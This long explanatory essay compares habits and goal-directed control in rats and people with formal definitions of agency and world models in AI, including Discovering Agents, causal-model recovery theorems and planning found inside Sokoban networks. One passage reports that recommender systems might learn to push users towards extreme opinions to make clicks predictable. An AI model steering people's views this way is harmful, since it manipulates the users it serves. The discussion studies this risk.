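In most of these tests, people had time to think, so if they had formed habits, they may have noticed what they were about to do and stopped themselves. Hardwick and colleagues tested this possibility in 2019. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people learned which of several responses went with each of four signals, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct responses for two of the signals and varied how long people had to prepare each response.

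People with more practice made the old response by mistake more often than people with less, but only when they had little time to prepare. Molinero and colleagues put the critical range at 300 to 600 milliseconds. With longer to prepare, the same people used their knowledge of the change to give the new response, and the effect of practice disappeared.

Hardwick's test changed which response was correct, so people could have made errors because they recalled a well-learned rule faster than its replacement. They might still have been using the old rule to pursue a goal. Luque and colleagues ran a test closer to those on rats, because they made an outcome less valuable. After three days of training, people who had to respond within half a second usually chose correctly, but they were slower when they had to replace a practised response. Practice increased this delay, but it disappeared when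 people had four seconds to respond.

A deadline does not always reveal an effect of training. In de Wit and colleagues' coin experiment, each symbol appeared for only a second, and people adjusted equally well to symbols they had practised for one day and symbols they had practised for three. People in the popcorn experiment also took a faster test at the end, which allowed 800 milliseconds for each picture. Out of 27 chances with each food, they pressed about 22 times for the one they preferred and fewer than three times for the other, again with no effect of training. Both deadlines were longer than the range in which Hardwick's participants slipped.

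The kind of adjustment may matter too. De Wit's participants had to hold back a response, while Hardwick's had to make a different one. Du and Haith (2025) argue that practice makes the choice and preparation of a response habitual much more readily than the decision to respond at all. On this view, someone can easily decide not to press a key, but once they decide to press something, they prepare the practised key first. This would also explain why Molinero and colleagues found no effect of practice, since their students had to stop pressing.

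Even if these explanations are right, they don't explain why Adams's rats kept pressing, since the rats also had only to stop and nobody hurried them. Rats may be worse than people at overriding a habit. But the experiments also differed in their training, because people usually learned two actions for two outcomes, often in alternation, while Adams's rats learned one action for one food. De Wit and colleagues suggest teaching people a single action while a second task keeps them busy, which would make the experiment more like the case of the driver with the radio on.

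### Popcorn at the cinema

Psychologists who study everyday behaviour, including Wendy Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal, reply that laboratory tests miss the habits people form in daily life. Three days of pressing keys for symbols is a poor substitute for years of making coffee in the same kitchen every morning. One diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254.

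Neal, Wood and colleagues ran a devaluation test with stale popcorn. In a cinema, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of the stale popcorn than people with a weaker habit. In a meeting room, habit strength did not predict how much they ate. If the people with strong habits liked popcorn more, or minded staleness less, they should have eaten more in the meeting room as well. The result resembles Bouton's finding that rats lost their habit in a chamber where they had not been trained.

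The cinema experiment tested an existing habit in the place where people had formed it, but the experimenters did not assign people to form the habit. People who often eat popcorn at films may also differ from others in what they want from an evening at the cinema. In addition, participants reported the strength of their own habits, which people may judge poorly. In the laboratory popcorn experiment, people who had trained for three days were more likely to say that they pressed without having to consciously remember to, yet they adjusted just as well as those who had trained for one day.

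An experiment could combine the strengths of both approaches by randomly assigning people to practise an action in their normal surroundings for weeks or months, then changing its outcome there. Molinero and colleagues describe recent attempts to train habits with phone apps as a promising step in this direction, but they think more research is needed to establish whether the apps measure habits reliably.

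## A mouse on ice: defining agents by whether they would adapt

In experiments on rats and people, researchers treat adjustment to a change as evidence of goal-directed control. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) goes further by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition is narrower than the usual one, in which an agent is anything that acts.

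Kenton and most of his co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They wanted a way to identify the parts of a machine learning system that pursue goals, and they started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit has a reason for that price, so it would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

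### Which way to go

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

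A mouse that goes right can find the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. Its chances are:

Right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25. The mouse now usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, and the two figures swap:

Right = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

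Left = 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70

A mouse that adapts goes left and keeps its 0.70 chance of cheese. A mouse that still goes right falls to 0.30.

In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is better when p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. The table applies this to several changes.

| Change | p | q | Chance of cheese, mouse that adapts | Chance of cheese, mouse that always goes right |
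|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 (right) | 0.70 |
| Ice slightly more slippery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 (right) | 0.58 |
| Ice much more slippery | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 (left) | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 (left) | 0.30 |
| Ice much more slippery and cheese usually on the left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 (right) | 0.70 |

We can tell the two mice apart only in the third and fourth rows. In the second row, both mice lose some cheese, but going right is still their best choice. A mouse that behaves as before has failed to adapt only if the change made another choice better.

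### Changing one trial or changing the rules

The example has three object-level variables, which describe what happens on a trial: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, p. The mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's usual location, q. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy.

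An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Putting the mouse in the left square changes its position on that trial but leaves the ice as slippery as before. Polishing the ice changes how the mouse's position depends on its choice.

Kenton and colleagues relate this to when an intervention happens. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agent settles on a policy, and the agent knows about it, so it can adapt. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards and without the agent's knowledge, so it can't. In their models, interventions on mechanisms are pre-policy and interventions on object-level variables are post-policy. If the experimenter secretly polishes the ice for a single trial, even the best planner will go right and have a 0.30 chance of cheese, so the experimenter learns nothing from the result about how the mouse chooses. The driver who hasn't heard about the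 roadworks can't adapt either.

When there are several agents, some may know about a change that others don't, as when only one of two drivers has heard the traffic report. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to such cases, because earlier work had assumed that either every agent could see an intervention or none could.

A mouse can't be told that the ice's slipperiness has changed, so it has to learn this from experience. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting it in the same three squares repeatedly, with the new slipperiness on every trial. The experimenter records the mouse's policy only once it has stopped changing.

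This makes their test much easier to pass than Dickinson's. Suppose a Q-learner with a low learning rate has stored values of 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left when p falls to 0.25. Its value for right drifts down towards 0.30. Because the rewards are random, a run of unrewarded trials will eventually push that value below the one for left. The Q-learner then goes left, finds cheese on about 70% of trials and stays there. It has no model of the ice and may have taken a long time to change, but it has adapted by the time the experimenter checks. A mouse whose choice was controlled only by a value-free habit of going right would fail.

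### Finding decisions and utilities

Researchers who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in the Netherlands as in Nepal, even though their altitudes are very different. This assumption fails for agents such as the mouse, whose policy depends on the ice and on where the cheese usually is. Kenton and colleagues' method is designed to find such dependences.

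The experimenter first varies one mechanism while holding all the others fixed, except the one that might respond. With the cheese usually on the right, the experimenter lowers p from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse's policy switches from right to left, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the ice to the policy. With p back at 0.75, moving the cheese to the left also changes the policy, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese's location to the policy.

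So far the ice and the cheese look alike, although the mouse wants only the cheese. To tell them apart, the experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese now ignores changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means. The experimenter can't do the same for getting the cheese, because nothing in the model comes after it.

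The experimenter also has to check that the policy changes because of what the choice leads to. One way is to carry the mouse to a random square whatever it does. If its policy still responded to the cheese's location, the response would have some other cause, but the mouse's policy stops responding to it.

An arrow that passes both checks is called a terminal edge. In the example, only the arrow from the cheese's location to the policy is terminal. The algorithm labels the mouse's choice, at the receiving end of this arrow, as a decision, and getting the cheese, at the other end, as a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.

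Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer under five assumptions. The strongest is that agents always choose the best available action, given what they know about the mechanisms. Agents also have to break ties the same way every time. Real mice don't reliably do either. If a mouse broke ties inconsistently and had nothing to gain from either direction, it might switch for no reason and appear to be responding to the cheese.

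The method can also go wrong when several agents are present. If a person and a robot assistant share a single utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent. If one agent's choice directly affects only the other's utility, the algorithm can fail to identify the first as an agent.

The method is useful for showing what a system is trying to influence. Websites that recommend content might learn to push people towards extreme opinions, because extreme opinions make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to train the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if engineers build the model from past data about users. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the predictions would then change, and training would produce a different policy. On their definition, such a system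 influences opinions in a goal-directed way, even though nobody rewarded it for actual clicks.

### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

Some things produce a result very well without being agents. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly reduces the flow of water as well as any plug. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size, and water would get past it. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the rock as an agent.

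A thermostat is a harder case because it does respond to its surroundings. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns the heater on. But the open window changes an object-level variable, the temperature, and the thermostat responds by following the same policy as before. Suppose instead that someone alters the heater so it cools the room. When the temperature drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat has not adapted, so on its own it isn't an agent.

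But if the designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

They treat most policies that come from reinforcement learning in the same way. Suppose engineers train a simulated mouse on ice with p at 0.75 until it always goes right, and then freeze its parameters. If p later falls to 0.25, the frozen policy will keep going right indefinitely and get cheese on 30% of trials. A new policy trained on the slippery ice would go left. The training process adapts, so the system that includes it is an agent, while the policy by itself generally is not.

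Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals the important point that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This explains why a thermostat seems more purposeful than the rock. Nobody chose the rock to fit the pipe, whereas a plumber cutting a plug to size would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe.

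The drawback is that this definition makes almost any manufactured object part of an agent. For example, people would make corkscrews in a different shape if corks were shaped differently, so a corkscrew and the process that created it would together count as an agent. Calling a thing an agent "together with its creation process" is informative only if one also specifies which process would adapt and how long that would take.

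### How far a frozen policy is like a habit

The simulated mouse's frozen policy resembles the driver's habit of turning left at the usual junction. Both seem to serve a goal as long as actions have their usual effects, but neither adapts when those effects change.

Unlike a frozen policy, a habit can still change with experience, including failure.

An animal with a habit usually also has other ways of choosing what to do. When Bouton's rats lost their lever-pressing habit in an unfamiliar chamber, goal-directed control took over. A frozen policy may have no alternative. In both respects, it is less flexible than an animal with a habit.

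In another respect, a frozen policy can be more flexible than a habit. Suppose engineers train the simulated mouse on both kinds of ice, with a lamp that is green when p is 0.75 and red when it is 0.25. The trained policy goes right when the lamp is green and left when it is red. With its parameters frozen, it still finds cheese on 70% of trials on either kind of ice, without further learning. It fails only when something changes that the lamp doesn't signal, or when someone swaps the colours. Some frozen networks can also adapt to a change by using what they have observed since they started running. So a frozen policy is like a habit only if its computation ignores what its actions now do, and freezing it doesn't guarantee that.

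### Who sorts the variables

The method starts from variables that someone has already sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey objected to this in a comment on *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton's 2022 post introducing the paper on the AI Alignment Forum. Carey had worked with some of the paper's authors on the incentives of AI systems.

Carey agreed that the definition works well once the variables are sorted, but the parts of a real animal aren't labelled. A researcher first has to decide what counts as a policy, and Carey asked whether a spinal reflex would. The researcher then has to decide which causes of the policy represent the action's effects. Those effects come after the action, so the policy can respond only to something earlier that represents them. If an ant fights for its colony, does its behaviour come from a representation of a wish to save the queen, and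 how accurate must its idea of the coming battle be? Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and he thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, accepted that the method relies on a division of the variables, but replied that repetition can supply one. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, such as slot machines. In each round it picks a machine and receives a payout. Its way of choosing in round 2 depends on which machine it picked in round 1 and what that machine paid. If someone changes the machines' odds in both rounds, the first payout carries information about the new odds, and the program's way of choosing in round 2 changes. The choice and payout in round 2 are object-level variables, while the odds and the way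 of choosing are mechanisms.

This answer works well for a learner that faces the same situation repeatedly and changes only between rounds. It helps less with Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment, in which rats ran into a barrier, turned back and took the long path within a single trial. Whether those rats changed their policy or followed one that already covered barriers depends on where the researcher starts a new round. For the thermostat, a round would have to be something like a generation of designs. Repetition can therefore separate mechanisms from object-level variables only after someone has decided what counts as a round.

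Everitt treated the reflex and the ant the way the paper treats the thermostat. He traced a spinal reflex to a decision that evolution made, because evolution would have given humans different reflexes in a different kind of world, and he said the same about the ant. He then suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify but a human would, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these ideas half-developed.

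This definition excludes the corkscrew and the thermostat, and it comes closer to what psychologists mean by goal-directed control. It still differs because a Q-learner that keeps learning adapts without anyone redesigning it, so it could be a proper agent even though it has no model of what its actions lead to.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a version of Carey's objection. A modeller can often write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm then detects an agent in only one of the two versions. The paper therefore drops mechanism variables and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, measured by how well a goal predicts behaviour.

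Leaving out ordinary variables can also change which variable counts as the decision and which as the utility. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, which in turn determines whether the readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, but "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to the chosen variables. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, therefore claim to detect agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

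The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action, and an actor chooses by those estimates. The algorithm detects two agents, a critic that aims at accurate estimates and an actor that aims at a high estimate. If the action's effects change but the critic's estimates stay the same, the actor would not adapt. A coarser model contains one agent that aims at reward. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected a coarser model to still contain agents, though not necessarily the same number, but said he had no results on this.

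*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that, under one condition, combining parts that never adapt does not produce something that adapts. The result concerns a variable in a coarse model that stands for several mechanisms in a more detailed one. If each mechanism keeps the same setting whatever happens to the others, the combined variable is not an agent in any non-trivial sense, provided that the coarse model keeps all the distinctions between its inputs.

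### Grading adaptation

Under a yes-or-no definition, a human who puts on a coat and a species that evolves thicker fur over thousands of years both count as adapting to the cold. MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues proposed grading adaptation instead, in the series of posts *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. They borrowed an ordering from Dennett, who distinguished agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others.

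They suggested four measures. Speed is how quickly a system adapts, which researchers could measure by making changes that last for different lengths of time. Effectiveness is how well the system does after a change. One measure of it is regret, the gap between what the system gets and the best it could have got. On the slippery ice, a mouse that goes left has a regret of 0, one that chooses at random has a regret of 0.20, and one that still goes right has a regret of 0.40.

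Robustness is the range of changes in the environment the system can cope with, such as slippery ice or a new location for the cheese. Retargetability is the range of changes in its goals it can cope with, such as wanting water instead of cheese. In the rat experiments, roughly speaking, contingency degradation tests robustness and outcome devaluation tests retargetability.

Separate grades are useful because a system can be better at one ability than another. In the simulated maze, the controller that stored destinations adapted immediately when the cheese went bad but kept choosing the wrong door after the doors changed places, so it was more retargetable than robust. Even speed needs a separate grade for each kind of change, because the rats that Halbout and colleagues trained adjusted within five minutes to having eaten their fill of one food but took days to respond to free food.

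MacDermott and colleagues leave open how to combine these measures into a single theory. The grades also depend on which changes the researcher tries. The mouse that always goes right does as well as possible under two of the four changes in the table, so a researcher who tried only those two would give it the highest grade.

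## What a system must have learned in order to adapt

An animal that knows what its actions lead to can adapt without new practice, but other systems might adapt this way without such knowledge. Some trained AI systems cope with many unfamiliar tasks even though engineers didn't build a model of the world into them, and a good set of shortcuts might explain their success.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which the agent was trained and those in which it now acts. A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each variable is to take each value given its direct causes.

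### Working out a causal model from a doctor's choices

The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from changes in the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who treats patients for pain, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

The doctor must decide whether to give a painkiller to everyone on a ward. Some patients may have disease A, disease B or both, but she can't tell which patients have which. The painkiller is worth 3 to a patient with disease B and −1 to a patient without it. If exactly a quarter of the ward has disease B, the average benefit is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, so she should give the painkiller if more than a quarter of the patients have disease B and withhold it if fewer do.

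Researchers want to know how common disease B would be among patients who had been cured of disease A. They ask the doctor what she would do on a ward where some patients have been cured of A only and the rest of both. She knows the proportions but not who is in which group. When nearly everyone has been cured of both, she withholds the painkiller. Suppose she starts giving it once half the ward has been cured of A only. At that point a quarter of the ward must have disease B, all of them in the half cured of A only. So 0.25 / 0.5 = 50% of the patients cured of A only have disease B.

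The researchers then ask about a ward where some patients have been given disease A and the rest have been cured of both diseases. This time she switches when the patients given A make up a third of the ward, so 0.25 / (1/3) = 75% of them have disease B. Disease B is more common when A is present than when a treatment has removed it, so A must be one of the causes of B. If the two answers had been the same, A would have had no effect on B.

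The researchers have now learned how one disease affects another, knowing only the doctor's goal and when she gives a painkiller. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent always chooses perfectly, the same method recovers the whole causal model of everything that affects its utility.

An imperfect doctor may switch slightly too early or too late. If her choices are never more than 0.1 per patient worse than the best choice, the two answers become ranges, 45% to 55% and 67.5% to 82.5%. These don't overlap, so the researchers still know that A causes B. If her choices may be up to 0.3 worse, the ranges are 35% to 65% and 52.5% to 97.5%. These overlap, so the researchers can no longer tell whether A affects B. In general, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and the weakest causal links are the first to disappear. Richens and Everitt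 also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

### What the theorem assumes

The doctor knows what has happened to each ward, and the theorem likewise assumes that someone tells the agent how conditions have changed. The theorem also applies to agents that adapt without being told, because they would do just as well if someone told them about the change and they ignored the information.

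The best action must also depend on the situation, because otherwise an agent could take the same action every time without learning anything. The theorem allows for rare exceptions, such as an environment in which a variable affects the spread of utility but not its average. Choices based on average utility could not reveal anything about that variable.

The range of changes is a more demanding condition. The agent must cope with every way of fixing, shifting or otherwise remapping the value of each relevant variable, and with every mixture of such changes. An animal that adapts to one blocked path or one spoiled food falls far short of this. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but did not work out how much.

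The theorem also assumes that the agent's action does not affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The painkiller, for example, relieves pain but does not change who has which disease. The assumption excludes levers, mazes and the mouse on ice, where the action works by changing something in the environment. Richens and Everitt think their result would extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

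Finally, the theorem concerns agents that adapt without retraining. The doctor is not allowed to try out painkillers on the new ward. An ordinary Q-learner can adapt to many changes without a model by practising under the new conditions.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two possible actions and two hidden variables, and the method had to find which variable affected the other. The simulated agents chose at random if the worse action was within the allowed regret, and otherwise chose the better one. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions before the change, the method was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

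These agents had not learned anything, because the researchers calculated the best action for them from the true environment. The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates careless choices, but it doesn't show that any trained system adapts widely enough for the theorem to apply.

### Recovering a map by changing the goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for environments that the agent's actions do affect. It keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goal instead. A world model here means an estimate of the transition probabilities, the same T(s, a, s′) that the planner used in the simulated maze.

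In their setting, the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with a δ of 0.2 has at least 80% of the best possible agent's chance of success.

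The mouse on ice can show how the recovery works. When it goes right from the middle square, it ends up on the right 75% of the time. Suppose it can always get back to the middle, and researchers want to find the 75% just by watching it choose. They set it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It can step left first, then go right from the middle 20 times and end up on the right more than k times.
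- It can step right first, then go right from the middle 20 times and end up on the right at most k times.

The mouse's first step shows which of the two it is attempting. If k is 14, it has a 62% chance of ending up on the right more than 14 times, so it steps left. If k is 15, its chance of ending up there more than 15 times is 41%, so it steps right. A perfect mouse therefore switches at 15, and the researchers estimate the probability as 15/20 = 0.75.

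A less competent mouse may switch at the wrong number. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a probability p is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal of going right 20 times has depth 41, because each attempt has two parts and the first step adds one. For a perfect mouse, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 0.10 of the truth. For a mouse with a δ of 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the formula only guarantees an estimate within 0.31. But if this mouse has the same δ on goals of depth 401, the error is again at most 0.10. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it succeeds with any reliability at very long tasks.

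The exception is what Richens and colleagues call a myopic agent, one that pursues only goals it must achieve in its next step. A mouse that wants to be on the right after one step goes right whether this works 60% or 99% of the time. Going right would be optimal even if both directions were equally likely to take it there, whatever that likelihood was. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's choices, even if those choices are always optimal.

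They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using ten agents for each length of training. Each agent first learned by wandering at random. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of wandering | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
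| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training improved the recovered model throughout. Increasing goal depth helped less beyond depth 50, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method still worked well on average.

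However, all of these agents were planners that built a model from their wandering and used it to compute their choices. The experiment usefully shows that researchers can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim about agents that nobody designed to have a model.

### New goals and new surroundings

The 2025 theorem is closer to outcome devaluation than to contingency degradation, because the agent must adapt to new goals while its actions keep the same effects. The theorem also fits the results from the simulated maze, where the controller that stored destinations instead of a map could adapt to the cheese losing its value but not to thirst. That controller lacked some of the information in a full map, so it was bound to fail at some goals.

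Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a room in the maze always contains both cheese and a smell of cheese. A rat that wants the cheese, or wants to avoid the smell, needs to know only that going to that room leads to both. If an experimenter then removes the smell with a fan, the rat needs to know that the cheese causes the smell and not the other way round, or it may conclude that the cheese has gone. It could not have learned which causes which just from finding the two together on every visit.

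### A map that nobody consults

Both theorems show that an adaptable agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model when it chooses. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not establish that the agent uses its model for planning.

A simulated rat could adapt without planning if it had a set of cards to consult. Suppose the rat can value each of the four places in the maze at any whole number from 0 to 5, and the doors can be in either of two arrangements. That makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 2,592 situations. Someone with a map works out the best door for each situation, writes it on a card and then throws the map away. The rat finds the card that matches its current values and the current door arrangement, and goes through the door written on it.

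This rat would switch doors on the first trial after the cheese went bad or the doors changed places, just as the planner did. Researchers could also recover the map from the cards, because the card for a rat that wants only cheese lists the door to the cheese, and the card for a rat that wants only water lists the door to the water. But the rat never considers where a door leads. Dickinson's definition requires a representation of what the action causes to help produce the choice, and here that representation was used only to write the cards, before the rat arrived.

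A real system that relied only on stored answers would be hard to build. The theorem about distributional shifts covers every mixture of changes, and a list of answers for all of them would never end. An agent that copes with so many situations probably computes at least some of its answers when it needs them. This practical argument about storage doesn't establish what the computation is. The agent might look ahead step by step, or it might use a compact formula that gives the right action without representing any future events.

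Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes three ways an agent can use what it knows about the world. It can plan with that knowledge while acting, or use it beforehand to generate simulated experience that improves its policy. The knowledge can also be implicit in a learned policy that maps situations directly to actions.

Poor performance doesn't prove that a system lacks a model, either. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good learned model may still perform badly because it makes planning mistakes, so their method could underestimate what it knows. Similarly, Coutureau and Killcross's well-trained rats still knew what pressing produced while they pressed out of habit. Researchers have to look at how a system arrives at its choices to find out whether it consults a model.

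### Frozen networks that adapt

What a system must have learned in order to adapt is easier to study in artificial neural networks, because researchers can inspect and change everything inside them. Some networks trained by model-free methods keep adapting after engineers freeze their parameters.

A frozen network can adapt by remembering recent events. Zhu points out that an agent's history can help it identify how an unfamiliar environment works, even when it can see everything about the current state. If a simulated mouse has tried to go right five times and slipped left on four of them, a network that remembers this can start going left. Its parameters stay the same, while the temporary activity that carries its memory changes. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free method to train a network with a memory on many related tasks, then froze it. In the two-step task,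 the frozen network's choices followed the pattern expected of a planner.

That pattern is only evidence about behaviour. The same problem arose in 2019, when Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push against a wall can make a puzzle impossible to solve. Guez and colleagues gave the network no model of the game and no planning procedure, but it still played well, and it played better with extra time to compute before moving. This looked like planning, but it could have come from a large collection of learned tricks.

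Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a model-free network to test whether it was planning. They counted it as planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

Bush and colleagues trained their network on 250 million moves in a game played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another to predict whether a box would leave it and in which direction.

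The probes predicted far better from the network's internal activity than from a picture of the board alone. Each probe needed only the activity for the square it was predicting, and adding activity for the neighbouring squares helped very little. The network had therefore already worked out much of what it was going to do and stored it in a kind of internal map of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing step.

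These paths changed while the network was computing. In some puzzles, it began with a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route turned out to be blocked. It extended paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples like these, so it is less conclusive than the evidence that the network forms plans.

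For the third requirement, Bush and colleagues changed the plan inside the network and found that this steered its moves, so the paths were not just a by-product. They also found that the plans emerged during training at the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time, as expected if it was using that time to plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that had also learned by a model-free method. Its internal activity includes "path channels", each associated with a direction. Strong activity in a channel at a given square represents a plan to push a box in that direction when the box is there. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and the network uses them to extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative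 values that keep paths from going through them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned transition model, so this network has a model and uses it while choosing.

### How far such a network can adapt

A Sokoban network can handle a new arrangement of walls without further training because it works out a new plan for each board. A table of fixed responses to familiar boards would not let it do this. Tolman and Honzik's rats similarly found a way round a new barrier.

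The network's plan is in its temporary activity, but its knowledge of what each move does is in its connections, which can't change once the network is frozen. If the rules changed so that moving towards a box pulled it instead of pushing it, a network that worked as Taufeeque and colleagues describe would presumably keep planning as if the move still pushed the box. Its goal would be equally hard to change if training had also built the aim of getting boxes onto targets into the connections.

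A network could avoid this if it learned to store the rules in its temporary activity as well. Training it on many versions of the game with different rules would encourage this, because it could then succeed only by working out which version it was playing, which training on a single version doesn't require. The changes a frozen network can adapt to therefore depend a good deal on how varied its training was.

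The name of a training method is a poor guide to how well the trained system will adapt. "Model-free" means that the engineers did not supply a model or a separate part for learning one, but the Sokoban networks learned to plan anyway. Engineers can also train a policy on simulated experience from a world model, then run the policy without the model. If that policy goes straight from situation to action, it will adapt no better than a habit when the effects of its actions change, even though its training was model-based.

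## Predicting a system's behaviour from its goal

We can predict what a system will do in new conditions by extrapolating from its past behaviour or by working out what would achieve its goal. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions two arguments about dangerous AI, shows the difference with an imaginary rat. Scientists train the rat to respond to a note by walking three steps to a lever and pushing it down for a food pellet. They put the rat six steps from the lever and sound the note again. The rat might take three steps and paw the air, or it might walk all six and push the lever.

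If a rat is trained to push a lever from three steps away, "it walks three steps and lowers its paw" and "it goes to the lever and pushes it" describe the training equally well. Suppose each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the action it favours and 0.1 to the alternative. Both favour the same action during training, so more training trials would not help to choose between them. From six steps away, the first favours stopping halfway and the second favours walking to the lever. If the rat walks to the lever, the trial favours the second hypothesis by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.

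Taking logarithms lets us add the evidence from separate trials. Each walk to the lever adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so three walks add 6.6 nats, or odds of 729 to 1. A trial on which the rat stops after three steps subtracts 2.2 nats. If the lever hypothesis is exactly right, the average gain is therefore 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.8 nats a trial. The earliest trials give the clearest evidence, because a rat that gets food only after six steps may learn a longer walk.

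Even a rat that goes straight to the lever may not be pressing it to get food. A habit of walking forward while the lever is ahead, and pawing once it is within reach, would also carry the rat six steps. To tell whether the rat is acting out of habit or to get food, the scientists would have to make the food unappealing, as Adams and Dickinson did. Each new change to the situation can distinguish between explanations that fit all the earlier behaviour equally well.

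### From planning to prediction

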